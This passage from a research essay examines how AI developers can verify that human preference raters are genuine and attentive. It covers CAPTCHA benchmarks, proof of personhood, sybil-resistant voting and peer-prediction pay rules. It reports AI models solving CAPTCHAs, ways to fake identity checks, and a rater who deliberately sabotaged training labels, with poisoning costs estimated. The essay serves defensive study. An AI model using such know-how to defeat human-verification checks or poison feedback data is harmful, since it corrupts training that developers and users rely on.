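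*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 18 types of CAPTCHA and found that, by December, models could solve many common types at about the same cost and speed as people. The models did well when they only had to recognise something in a picture, but badly when they had to add up dice, click on icons in order or place a dot precisely. When the researchers redesigned an animal-selection puzzle to also require counting and precise location, the best models' success rate fell from over 95% to 0%.

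Newer models did better in *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight of them on ten types of CAPTCHA in June 2026. The table shows the three strongest.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean web page | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| Page with distracting content | 79% | 66% | 70% |
| Harder versions of five types | 62% | 24% | 37% |
| Eight types, with checks on how the model clicked and dragged | 24% | 45% | 26% |

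The last row is the most encouraging for website owners. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 88% of puzzles of the same eight types without those checks. But a 24% success rate stops a machine only if attempts are limited. If attempts are independent, a machine given ten fresh puzzles would solve at least one about 93% of the time.

Reports from September 2026 conflict on how well AI models can solve CAPTCHAs. *« I'm Not a Robot »* (Lausson, 2026) cites an OpenAI engineer who said that GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a game made of deliberately maddening CAPTCHAs. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) discusses an Anthropic report in which one of the company's most powerful models couldn't decide which shape was the odd one out and went over the same images until the test expired. Schneier found it hard to know what to believe. One of his readers,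 who had spent years in biology, couldn't get past the game's fourth level, where players must select the vegetables.

The conjecture has held up badly as a foundation for proof of human work, although some models still fail some puzzles. The puzzles have to be too hard for the best model that anyone can rent, so a design that worked against the models of late 2025 needs testing again after each new release. AI models have already beaten the timed puzzles of the Human Challenge Oracle.

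Even a puzzle that no machine could solve would not show which person solved it. Commercial solving services already combine AI models with human labour, and a rater could pay one to do the part that requires a human.

### Why a label is harder to check than a puzzle

A rater can spend a few seconds solving a CAPTCHA in person and then paste the comparison into a chatbot, so the CAPTCHA doesn't prove that a human did the rating. That proof would have to come from the label itself.

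*Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles* (Ali, Caprolu and Di Pietro, 2020) counts tests that consume human attention as puzzles, alongside hash puzzles. A rater's label doesn't qualify, because it isn't quick to check. If a careful comparison of two answers takes five minutes, a careful check takes about as long, because the checker has to read the same answers. The collector also can't set the difficulty, because it can assign longer texts but can't make the rater read them.

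Checking a label may also fail to show whether the rater did the work, because the comparison may have no single right answer. If honest raters agree 73% of the time, as those for InstructGPT did, a second rater would disagree with an honest rater on 27% of comparisons and with a guesser on 50%, so one disagreement is weak evidence of guessing. The collector would have to check about 50 labels to tell a guesser from an honest rater with a 5% risk of error in each direction, which would take over four hours at five minutes per label. The raters in the dataset by Zhang and colleagues made only about 65 comparisons each, so the collector would have to redo most of their work.

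A choice between two answers doesn't show how much effort went into it. Someone who reads for five minutes and chooses answer A leaves the same record as someone who clicks A after half a second or copies a chatbot's choice. Asking for written reasons as well gives the collector more to examine, but a chatbot can write those too.

### Contractors dismissed for using AI

This has become a practical problem for OpenAI. In September 2026, Joseph Cox of 404 Media reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Eight days later, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), he reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Some of those projects have more than 10,000 contractors.

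Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots (too many dashes, for example), and very fast work. An internal document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to explain their suspicions to the person under review, who could use the explanation to hide AI use better.

The same document forbids reviewers to use AI, even to translate or correct their grammar. It also forbids them to use AI detection tools such as GPTZero, on the grounds that they are unreliable. Even a fairly good detector would wrongly flag many people. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 raters use AI, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It would flag 800 raters who used AI and 450 who didn't, so 36% of the flags would be wrong.

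People can be wrong when they suspect that work was done by AI, and nobody in Cox's report measured how often. One contractor said that colleagues often post examples in a chat channel and ask whether they are AI, and that "usually the answer is yes". Those answers come from other contractors, who don't know for certain. Another contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox a termination letter that cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that employed two of Cox's sources, said that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

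Dismissals include only the people who were caught, so they don't show how common AI use is. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of the online workers they hired to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), put the rate at around 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking them not to use it and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. The rate could be very different among people who compare answers today, because these workers had to write text and chatbots have improved a lot since 2023.

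Cox also interviewed someone who had trained models for various AI companies and sometimes tried to sabotage the training by choosing the worst answer. At other times this person paid no attention and chose at random. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too. Those other raters would offer more protection if several people judged each comparison.

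No proof of human work would have stopped this rater, because a human made every choice, but an accuracy test might have. A rater who chooses the worse answer half the time and guesses the other half is right on only about 25% of clear-cut questions, well below chance.

### What gold questions can catch

Gold questions test accuracy directly. Suppose a collector mixes 20 of them into a rater's work and requires 14 correct answers. If the rater gets each one right with probability $p$, independently, the chance of passing is

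$$\sum_{k=14}^{20}\binom{20}{k}p^k(1-p)^{20-k}.$$

The table compares this test with one that is twice as long and has a slightly lower pass mark.

| Rater | Passes with 14 of 20 | Passes with 26 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| Judges honestly and is right 75% of the time | 78.6% | 94.6% |
| Copies a chatbot that is right 90% of the time | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

The short test stops most people who guess, but it also fails more than a fifth of honest raters. Doubling its length to 40 gold questions largely fixes that, but those questions would be most of the job for a rater who makes only 65 comparisons. The short test is also weaker against partial effort, since a rater who normally gets 75% right but guesses on half of the questions still passes about a third of the time. Someone who can open new accounts freely could pass it by guessing every answer, after about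 17 attempts on average.

Neither test catches a rater who copies a strong chatbot. Such a rater passes more often than an honest one, and a stricter pass mark would widen the gap. Copying is a problem even if the chatbot's answers are good, because the collector could have got them directly for a fraction of the price. The collector pays people for judgements that don't depend on the model's mistakes, and gold questions don't measure that independence.

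The collector could choose gold questions that popular chatbots get wrong. Suppose it finds ten of these, and honest raters give the chatbot's wrong answer 25% of the time. An honest rater would then match the chatbot on eight or more of the ten only about once in 2,400 tests, while someone who always copies it would match on all ten. This could work well against lazy copying. But the collector has to replace the questions whenever a better model comes out, and each generation leaves fewer to choose from. It also needs trustworthy people to confirm that the chatbot is wrong. A rater who uses AI only on difficult technical questions might answer the gold questions unaided and never be caught.

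### Watching how raters work

The collector can watch the rater instead of judging the answers. The easiest method is to record how long each label takes. Two replies of 500 words each take about four minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a rater who chooses within ten seconds can't have read them both. This catches people in a hurry, but a rater who knows about the timer can wait. Ali and colleagues distinguish puzzles that prove the passage of time from those that require a human, and a timer only proves that time has passed. Waiting also adds little time per label if the rater has several accounts open and lets the timers run at the same time.

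Keystroke logs can show whether a rater pasted a comment or typed it with normal pauses and corrections. Veselovsky and colleagues used keystroke data in their 2023 estimate. But when the task is to click on one of two answers, there is almost nothing to log. A rater can also read a chatbot's comment from a phone and retype it.

The tests by Song and colleagues show that a machine operating the page itself can fail checks on clicking and dragging. Those checks wouldn't detect a person who asks a chatbot for the answer and then clicks on it, because a person is still using the mouse.

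Supervised sites come closest to a real proof. Raters could work in an office, without phones, on computers that block chatbots, which would make copying much harder. If each supervisor watches 20 raters and earns the same wage, supervision adds 5% to the wage bill, plus the cost of the office. But the collector would lose most raters who work from home, including many specialists, and those who remained would share the same working conditions and perhaps the same mistakes. A supervisor can also see that raters are looking at their screens, but not whether they are thinking about what is on them. And while anyone can check a hash, a developer in another country would have to trust the contractor's account of all this.

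None of these methods suits ordinary chatbot users who give feedback on their own conversations. *Users as Annotators* points out that the company can't insert gold questions, because the users write the prompts, and can't ask them to judge the same thing twice. The method it proposes instead depends on how often each user prefers the stronger of two models. Let $\mu$ be the probability that an attentive user prefers the stronger model's reply, and let $\eta$ be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. Then

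$$\Pr(\text{the user picks the stronger model's reply}) = \frac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \frac12\right).$$

For one pair of models, $\mu$, the probability that an attentive user chooses the stronger model, was 0.74. Out of 50 comparisons, an attentive user would choose the stronger model about 37 times and a random clicker about 25 times. The collector needs to know $\mu$ to interpret these counts. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive if $\mu$ is 0.6, but mostly guessing if $\mu$ is 1. The paper suggests estimating $\mu$ from a few dozen expert labels.

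The experiments simulated 400 users with 50 labels each, using a reward model in place of an attentive person. Training only on labels from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the starting model from 58% to 64% in one test and from 67% to 68% in another. Filtering made no difference when both replies came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then look alike.

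Real users are harder to classify than simulated ones. Someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter replies would look careless. A user who pasted both replies into a good chatbot and let it choose might pick the stronger model's reply even more often than a careful person does, so the method would count that user as fully attentive.

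## Is it enough to know that each rater is one real person?

Douceur's remedy for fake identities is a trusted agency that certifies real ones. A labelling company can use this remedy because it decides whom to hire and pay.

Limiting each person to one account also makes other checks work better. A guesser gets only one attempt at a gold test, and a banned rater can't return under a new name.

### Documents and faces

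In the usual check, a rater uploads a selfie and a photo of an identity document, or shows their face and the document on a video call. This is evidence that somebody has the document and looks like its photo. If the company keeps the document numbers, it can also catch anyone who registers twice with the same document.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, warned that AI could already fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that asking people to turn their heads on a video call was becoming less reliable. Fraudsters can also do without AI by buying photos of real people holding up their passports. Phone numbers and email addresses are weaker evidence, because one person can easily get several.

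If a developer uses two contractors, someone with one genuine passport can work for both. Unless the contractors compare their lists of raters, that person might supply two of the three labels on the same comparison.

### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to one distinct human, without necessarily showing who it is. A simple version is the pseudonym party, where people gather in person and each leaves with one token. All the parties happen at the same time, so nobody can attend two and collect extra tokens. For raters in 77 countries, that would mean holding events in every time zone at the same moment.

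World ID, from the company World, uses irises instead. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, describes how a device called an Orb photographs a person's irises and creates an encrypted record, which World says it can't read. When the person needs to prove their identity, an app compares an image from their phone camera with that record. In October 2026, World announced that Zoom and several financial firms were adopting the system. The financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees, and a supervised labelling site could do the same.

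According to Eightco (2026), an investor in World, more than 39 million people had joined by July 2026, but Orbs had verified only about 18 million of them. World's target is a billion. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that each client company chooses its own level of verification, so a collector that wanted one account per person would have to require the iris scan. The collector would also depend on the company's survival. TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) reports that World's developer was cutting jobs and had struggled to show how the Orb could make money.

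Adler and colleagues propose a broader category, personhood credentials, which governments or other organisations could issue with or without biometrics. (Some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded World, but the paper doesn't endorse any particular system.) A personhood credential has to meet two requirements:

- **Credential limits:** an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and checks from time to time that the original holder still has it.
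- **Unlinkable pseudonymity:** the holder appears under a different pseudonym on each service, and nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer cooperate.

The holder opens an account by sending the service a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they have a valid credential not yet used there and reveals nothing else about them.

Both requirements leave gaps that matter for labelling. The limit is one credential per issuer, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single organisation has too much power. If a collector accepts five issuers, one person could open five accounts and fill a panel of five. If 2% of raters did this and everyone else had one account, that 2% would hold about 9% of the accounts. The collector could prevent this by accepting only one issuer.

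If each contractor runs its own service, unlinkability would also prevent them from finding a shared rater, even by comparing lists. To detect shared raters, the developer would have to run the sign-up itself, so that each rater has the same pseudonym whichever contractor pays them.

### Identities for sale

A credential shows who enrolled, but someone else may be using it. There is little public data on how many rater accounts people rent, sell or duplicate. For online accounts in general, Adler and colleagues cite a very uncertain estimate that the underground market for registering them was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

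In 2023, Gizmodo relayed a report by the Chinese news site BlockBeats that people in China were buying iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. The company behind World ID said the sellers were handing over verified World IDs rather than iris data. It told The Block that people had been paid to sign up for an ID that then went to somebody else's app, but that there had been only "a few hundred instances". About 1.7 million people had signed up, so that is roughly one in 5,000, counting only the cases the company noticed.

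At that price, a rater could quickly earn back the cost of a second identity. Zhang and colleagues paid raters at least $28 an hour, so a $30 ID would cost about an hour's wages. IDs would also be cheap for a saboteur. In the earlier example, 300 false labels were enough to reverse a model's output about a medicine's dose. With a limit of 65 labels per account, a saboteur who could choose which comparisons to judge would need five accounts, or $150 worth of IDs.

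Repeated face checks make selling a credential harder, because the seller has to be available for each one. But Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever people can lend credentials secretly, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs.

### Voting when nobody can check identities

A voting rule that gives people no reason to vote twice is a weak substitute for identity checks. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) shows how little a rule can do if it must treat all options alike and ensure that nobody ever gains by casting extra votes or by staying away.

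With two answers, the argument is short. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that the rule picks answer A when it receives $a$ votes for A and $b$ for B. Suppose A already has at least one vote. If another vote for A raised $P$, someone who prefers A would gain by voting again. If it lowered $P$, someone who prefers A would gain by staying away. So $P$ can't change, and the same is true of extra votes for B. Therefore

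$$P(100,1) = P(1,1) = \tfrac12.$$

The best such rule picks the raters' answer if they all agree and otherwise flips a coin. If 11 honest raters are each right 80% of the time, this rule is right only 54% of the time, compared with 80% for a single rater and 98.8% for a majority vote.

With more than two options, the rule is even less responsive. Conitzer proves that it must either choose at random or draw two options at random and apply the same procedure to them. If everyone ranks the same reply first out of four, that reply still wins at most half the time, because the draw excludes it the other half.

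Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, found that the result improves if extra votes cost something. Suppose getting the preferred answer is worth 1 to a voter, and each vote after the first costs $c$. When both answers have votes and A is ahead, the best rule picks A with probability

$$\min\Big\{1,\; \tfrac12 + c\,(a-b)\Big\}.$$

An extra vote then raises the chance of winning by at most $c$, so it isn't worth buying. In a large electorate the margin is usually wide enough for the majority's choice to win outright.

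This protection weakens when supporters of an answer share the cost of extra votes, since each vote benefits all of them. The rule then has to give every vote less influence, as the last column shows.

| Votes for A and B | Chance that A wins if extra votes are free | If each extra vote costs 0.15 | If supporters can share that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5–2 | 50% | 95% | 66% |
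| 60–40 | 50% | 100% | 56% |
| 100–1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

For labels, $c$ is probably very small. Somebody who uses a $30 identity for 1,000 labels pays three cents per label. If swaying one label is worth $3 to them, $c$ is 0.01, and an answer that leads by 4 votes to 1 wins only 53% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that anyone who votes more than once does so to influence the result. Someone who runs five accounts to collect five wages doesn't care which answer wins, so no voting rule would discourage them.

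In another paper, Conitzer (2007) proposes a compromise between checking everyone and checking no one. The organiser looks at the votes first, then checks whether particular groups of them came from different people. A collector could run this check on accounts that repeatedly decide close comparisons together.

### Allowing for some fake accounts

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, accept that some fake accounts will get through and try to limit the damage with voting rules that favour the status quo. A rule is safe if fake voters can't force a change that most genuine voters oppose, and live if genuine voters can still make a change despite the fake ones.

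Let $\sigma$ be the share of voters who are fake. In the worst case for safety, they all vote for the change. To be sure that most genuine voters want it too, the organiser needs more than

$$\sigma + \frac{1-\sigma}{2} = \frac12 + \frac{\sigma}{2}$$

of all the votes. In the worst case for liveness, all the fakes vote against the change, so the genuine voters' share, $1-\sigma$, has to exceed that threshold on its own. This is possible only if $\sigma < 1/3$.

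With 10% fake voters, a change needs more than 55% of the votes. If all the fakes oppose it, about 61% of genuine voters have to support it. Shahaf and colleagues compare the one-third limit to the Byzantine one, but it has a different cause. A majority vote can tolerate almost half of the voters being fake if it only has to protect unanimous opinions. The supermajority rule tolerates fewer because it also protects narrow majorities who want to keep things as they are.

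Labelling doesn't always have a status quo, because a rater may be comparing two new replies. The rule would suit a decision about whether to replace a model's current behaviour, such as declining to give opinions on elections.

Many people also don't vote. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, extend the analysis to a population in which a share $\mu$ consists of genuine people who abstain. If the abstainers could have any opinions, a rule can be both safe and live only if

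$$3\sigma + 2\mu < 1.$$

With 10% fakes, a rule can give both guarantees only if fewer than 35% abstain. The paper lists 35% as a case that works, but its own theorem rules out a guarantee at exactly that limit. Once half the population abstains, no rule can give both guarantees, even without any fakes.

If abstainers are a random sample of genuine people, the condition relaxes to $3\sigma + \mu < 1$, so fakes must make up less than a third of those who vote. A collector can approximate random abstention by assigning comparisons at random. It can't do so with a thumbs-up button, because delighted or annoyed users are probably more likely to press it.

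All these rules require an estimate of $\sigma$. Shahaf and colleagues suggest sampling voters and judging whether each is genuine, for example from a Facebook profile. Relying on profiles was more reasonable in 2019 than it is now, because AI can fill a profile with convincing photos and posts. But a collector could check a random sample much more thoroughly than it could check everyone. If it met 100 randomly chosen raters in person and all were genuine, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of its accounts were fake.

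### What a verified rater can still do

Suppose all these checks work perfectly, so that 11 accounts belong to 11 different people. If three of them agree to give the same wrong answer, the majority is right only 79.7% of the time, as before. Maleki and colleagues similarly argue that proof of personhood and pseudonym parties control who gets in but not how people gain influence afterwards.

A credential also doesn't show whether a rater is skilled. A real person may know nothing about medicine, or may have learned the same outdated dose as everyone else. Verified raters can take bribes or paste every question into a chatbot. Adler and colleagues acknowledge the chatbot problem when they discuss a dating site that bans AI-written messages. A user could prove their personhood at sign-up and then hand the account to an AI, so the site would have to look for signs of this, such as activity at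 all hours.

### Privacy and exclusion

Someone who rates hundreds of replies about religion, abortion or their own government leaves a detailed record of their opinions, and a contractor that has their passport can link that record to their name. If a rater's iris scan leaks, they can't replace their irises the way they could replace a password.

Personhood credentials could keep names out of that record. They would help paid raters less, because the contractor normally needs to know whom it is paying. The contractor could keep payment records separate from labels, but raters would have to trust it to do so. The credentials seem better suited to unpaid feedback from the public, where the developer has no other reason to ask for a name.

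Consent is another concern when people enrol because they need the money. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, quotes a bus terminal worker in Nairobi who heard in 2023 that a nearby Orb booth was paying people: "The money will help me. Right now life isn't easy." In February 2026, Biometric Update reported similar criticism of World's growth in Latin America. TechSpot notes that several countries have investigated or restricted the project.

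Checking documents excludes a different group of people. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. Labels meant to represent the public would lack these people's judgments, even if every rater were perfectly verified. A collector could include more of them by accepting several kinds of proof, but some people could then register more than once.

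## Can payment reward effort that nobody can check?

The Byzantine theorems limit how many participants are faulty and assume that the rest follow the protocol. Economists assume instead that every participant does whatever pays best. On that view, the number of careless raters depends on how the collector pays them. A bad payment rule could make all of them careless, and a good one could make careful work pay best for every rater. Even a good rule wouldn't stop a saboteur who doesn't care about the money.

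Suppose a careful comparison takes five minutes, which a rater values at $2.50, and the collector pays $3 for any label. The rater gains 50 cents by comparing carefully and $3 by clicking at random. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment rules and starts from this problem: a purely self-interested person won't make a costly effort that earns nothing extra. Bitcoin avoids the problem by paying only for work that every node can check. A collector who can't check a label has to pay for something else, and the obvious candidate is agreement with other raters.

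### Paying raters who agree

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays two raters when their labels match. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in 2004 in a game where two strangers describe the same picture and score if they type the same word. The rule rewards people for guessing what others will say. Lehmann points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

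Paying raters when their labels match, known as output agreement, can suppress the labels a developer wants. Suppose 10% of replies are harmful and careful raters are right 80% of the time. They will label 26% of replies harmful, mostly by mistake. When one rater thinks a reply is harmful, the chance that a second rater agrees is only 38%, so the first is more likely to get a match by calling the reply safe. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) explains that output agreement rewards honesty only if each rater's own answer is also the one that others are most likely to give.

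If pay depends on agreement, two raters can do even better by calling every reply safe without reading it. They will then always agree, while two careful raters agree 68% of the time.

### Paying for a good prediction

In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays raters according to how well their labels predict someone else's. The rater just gives a label. The collector works out what that label implies about the next rater and scores the prediction. In the example, "harmful" implies a 38% chance that a second rater will also say "harmful", and "safe" implies a 22% chance. One suitable score is

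$$1 - (y - q)^2,$$

where $q$ is the implied probability and $y$ is 1 if the second rater says "harmful" and 0 otherwise. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is highest when $q$ is the true probability. If the second rater is honest, somebody who thinks a reply is harmful can expect 0.763 for saying so and 0.735 for calling it safe. Honesty now pays, even though the second rater will probably disagree.

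Game theorists call this a truthful equilibrium because nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Another equilibrium is for all raters to call everything safe. Each rater then scores 0.953, compared with an average of 0.813 when all are honest, and anyone who answers differently scores lower.

The collector must also know in advance how common harmful replies are and how accurate raters are, and the raters must share those beliefs. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to train AI models instead of to pay people. They call the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic and prove that the method can approximately do without it if the pool of participants is large and varied enough.

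Real people do find the dishonest equilibria. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested a family of payment rules that includes the one by Miller and colleagues. Nearly 2,000 online workers played a Halloween game in which each secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears and told a clown which they had. In most versions, groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds, and the clown paid each player according to everyone's claims.

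| Payment rule | What happened by the end |
|---|---|
| Honesty earns $0.91 a round on average; everyone claiming M&M's earns $1.50 | Everyone claimed M&M's in about 46% of games; no more than 5% of games were honest |
| Everyone making the same claim earns $1.50, whichever it is | Everyone claimed gummy bears in 36% of games; under 4% were honest |
| Honesty earns $0.50; everyone making the same claim earns $0.15 | Under 2% of games settled on a single claim; none became honest |
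| A flat $0.90, playing alone | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

The third row is the most discouraging because players could earn more there by being honest than by all making the same claim, and they still didn't settle on honesty. Flat payment did best, although it gave no reason to be honest. But the experiment favored flat pay, since players only had to report a sweet they had already seen, while a rater has to read two long answers first. After each round, the players also saw what the others had claimed, which made it easier to coordinate.

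### Asking raters what others will say

In 2004 Prelec proposed a scoring method, the Bayesian truth serum, that doesn't require the collector to know the raters' beliefs in advance. Each rater gives a label and predicts how many others will give each label. Raters earn more for accurate predictions and for choosing a label that turns out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of raters say "harmful" and the typical prediction was 20%, that label scores $\ln(0.30/0.20)$, or 0.41, while "safe" scores $\ln(0.70/0.80)$, or −0.13. This favours honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do.

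The original version needs a large crowd for every question, though later versions work with two or three people. Like peer prediction, it has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as honesty.

Prelec's truth serum is also hard to explain. Prelec suggested simply assuring people that honesty maximises their reward, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real. When the donation was hypothetical, people said they would give 77%, but those told that honest answers paid best said 47%. The assurance works, but it would presumably work just as well if the truth serum were not used to calculate the payments. It is also not always true. Lehmann cites a study in which honest answers did not maximise people's expected rewards. Raters who work for months and compare their pay might notice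 that honesty does not always pay best.

Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these mechanisms is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. A trial by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 people produced one of the more promising results. People paid for predicting a skilled group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive, and about as accurate as those paid for matching the real outcome. The people predicting the skilled group's forecasts may have assumed that the group was close to the truth, which ordinary raters might not assume about one another.

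### Subtracting the agreement that takes no effort

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses raters' labels on several comparisons to separate agreement that comes from careful reading from agreement that would happen anyway. Its rule gives a rater one point for matching a second rater on a comparison they both judged. It takes away a point if the first rater's label on another comparison matches the second rater's label on a third. Careful reading doesn't help raters match across different comparisons, so the deduction estimates how often the two would agree without it.

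The table assumes that careful raters are right 80% of the time and that the better answer is equally likely to come first or second.

| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Match on the same comparison | Match on different comparisons | Rater 1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | Careful and honest | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Tosses a coin | Careful and honest | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks the first answer | Careful and honest | 50% | 50% | 0 |
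| Tosses a coin | Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks the first answer | Always picks the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Careful, then reports the opposite | Careful and honest | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work by everyone is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. The collector doesn't need to know how accurate anyone is. If each comparison has even a tiny chance of including a trusted rater who works honestly, careful, honest work by everyone is essentially the only equilibrium.

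When both raters are right with probability $p$ and a share $h$ of the true answers are of one kind, the average score is

$$2(2p-1)^2\,h(1-h).$$

(The closed form printed in the paper omits the 2, but the line before it gives this result.) A point must be worth at least $2.50/0.18, or about $14, to repay $2.50 worth of effort. For the safety labels, where only 10% of replies are harmful, it must be worth about $39. Some raters would have negative totals by bad luck. Adding one point to every score would prevent that, but then a coin-tosser would also earn $14 per label.

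The rule needs at least two raters for each comparison it scores, but much preference data has only one. It also assumes that the comparisons are alike and that raters don't know whose labels the collector will compare with theirs.

### When pay depends on passing a threshold

These results are about average scores. Honesty may stop being the best choice if a collector gives a bonus above some threshold or dismisses whoever scores lowest. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues give an example in which two raters judge the same two comparisons, and each comparison is used once for the reward and once for the deduction. With 80% accuracy, an honest rater gets the worst possible score, −1, about 5% of the time, while someone who always picks the first answer never does. Always picking the first answer is therefore safer if the collector dismisses anyone who scores −1.

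They therefore ask for a stronger property, stochastically dominant truthfulness. If the other rater is honest, then for every threshold $t$ and every dishonest strategy,

$$\Pr(\text{honest score} \ge t) \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{dishonest score} \ge t).$$

Honesty is then best under any payment that rises with the score. A collector can get this property from any truthful rule with bounded scores by using the final score as the probability of winning a fixed prize. But a single lottery discards most of the information in the score. For output agreement on 100 questions, it makes the score ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to the score's random variation.

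Under a rule called enforced agreement, the collector fixes in advance how many times each answer must appear. Suppose the collector expects 26 "harmful" labels per 100 replies. If a rater gives only ten, the collector changes 16 randomly chosen "safe" labels to "harmful" and then counts matches with another rater. Under plain output agreement, which counts matches without changing any labels, a lazy rater who calls everything safe would match an honest rater 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a careful rater. Under enforced agreement, the lazy rater's matches fall to 62%, while the careful rater still gets about 67%.

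The proof covers questions with two possible answers. It also requires another rater to be more likely to say "harmful" when the first rater thinks so than when the first rater doesn't. This condition is much easier to satisfy than the one for output agreement. The stronger property fails with three or more answers.

The measurements come from simulations based on real labels, not from raters responding to pay. In one simulation, 50 raters each judged 50 items, with five raters per item, and raters who scored above a threshold received a bonus. The enforced agreement rule with realistic target counts needed the smallest total payment at all four effort levels tested. Among rules with the stronger property, it was also the most sensitive to effort on two-answer questions, except when the two answers were almost equally common.

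### Shortcuts that everyone can see

All these rules assume that raters must do the work to agree in an informative way. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that raters usually have something easier to agree on. Students grading essays can see length and spelling mistakes at a glance, and someone comparing two chatbot replies can see which is longer.

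Suppose two raters always pick the longer reply, which is listed first in half of the comparisons. Their answers always match when they label the same comparison, and match half the time when they label different ones. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule subtracts the second rate from the first, so each rater gets 0.5 points per label for no effort, nearly three times what careful raters earn. The deduction doesn't remove their reward, because their answers vary from one comparison to the next. They don't need to conspire, as long as each expects the other to use the same shortcut.

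Gao and colleagues prove that changing the payment formula cannot remove the problem if the rule compares raters only with one another and works without prior knowledge of how their information is distributed. Of any two kinds of information that raters could report under such a rule, one pays at least as much as the other, and that one may be the kind that takes no effort to obtain. If it is, every rater prefers the equilibrium in which nobody works.

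A chatbot's verdict is an especially good shortcut because it is available for every comparison and often sounds right. The collector can get it too, and *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to remove the advantage of copying. Its method makes the deduction only across comparisons on which the collector's own chatbot gave the same verdict. Two raters who copy that chatbot exactly also match on all of those comparisons, so their score drops to zero. If the chatbot is also right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the raters', careful raters still score about 0.12.

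They tested it on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, replacing up to 20% of the raters with simulated raters who used AI and adding others who guessed or nearly always gave the most common label. The method ranked a real rater above a simulated cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the same kind of score without the chatbot's labels. In the worst tenth of trials, the method's figure was 77% or less. The figure for the score without the chatbot's labels was 43% or less, meaning that it tended to rank cheats above real raters in those trials.

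The protection depends on the collector choosing a chatbot similar enough to the one the cheating raters use. When the two models differed, the cheaters' labels often stayed substantially correlated with human labels. Even two runs of the same model were not fully independent after the adjustment, so a rater who reads both answers and then mixes in the chatbot's verdict could still gain. GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models tested, and the tests treated all the original raters as honest. A collector could presumably adjust for length in the same way, but it would have to anticipate each shortcut raters might use.

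### How often does the collector have to check?

The alternative is to compare some labels with the truth. Gao and colleagues propose a flat payment for most labels, and for a random few, a reward that depends on agreement with a trusted evaluator. Let $c$ be the cost of effort, $B$ the bonus for matching the trusted answer, and $a_{\text{work}}$ and $a_{\text{lazy}}$ the chances of a match with and without effort. Careful work pays if the probability of a check is at least

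$$p = \frac{c}{B\,(a_{\text{work}} - a_{\text{lazy}})}.$$

With $c = \$2.50$, careful raters who are right 80% of the time, and a trusted evaluator who is always right, the rates are:

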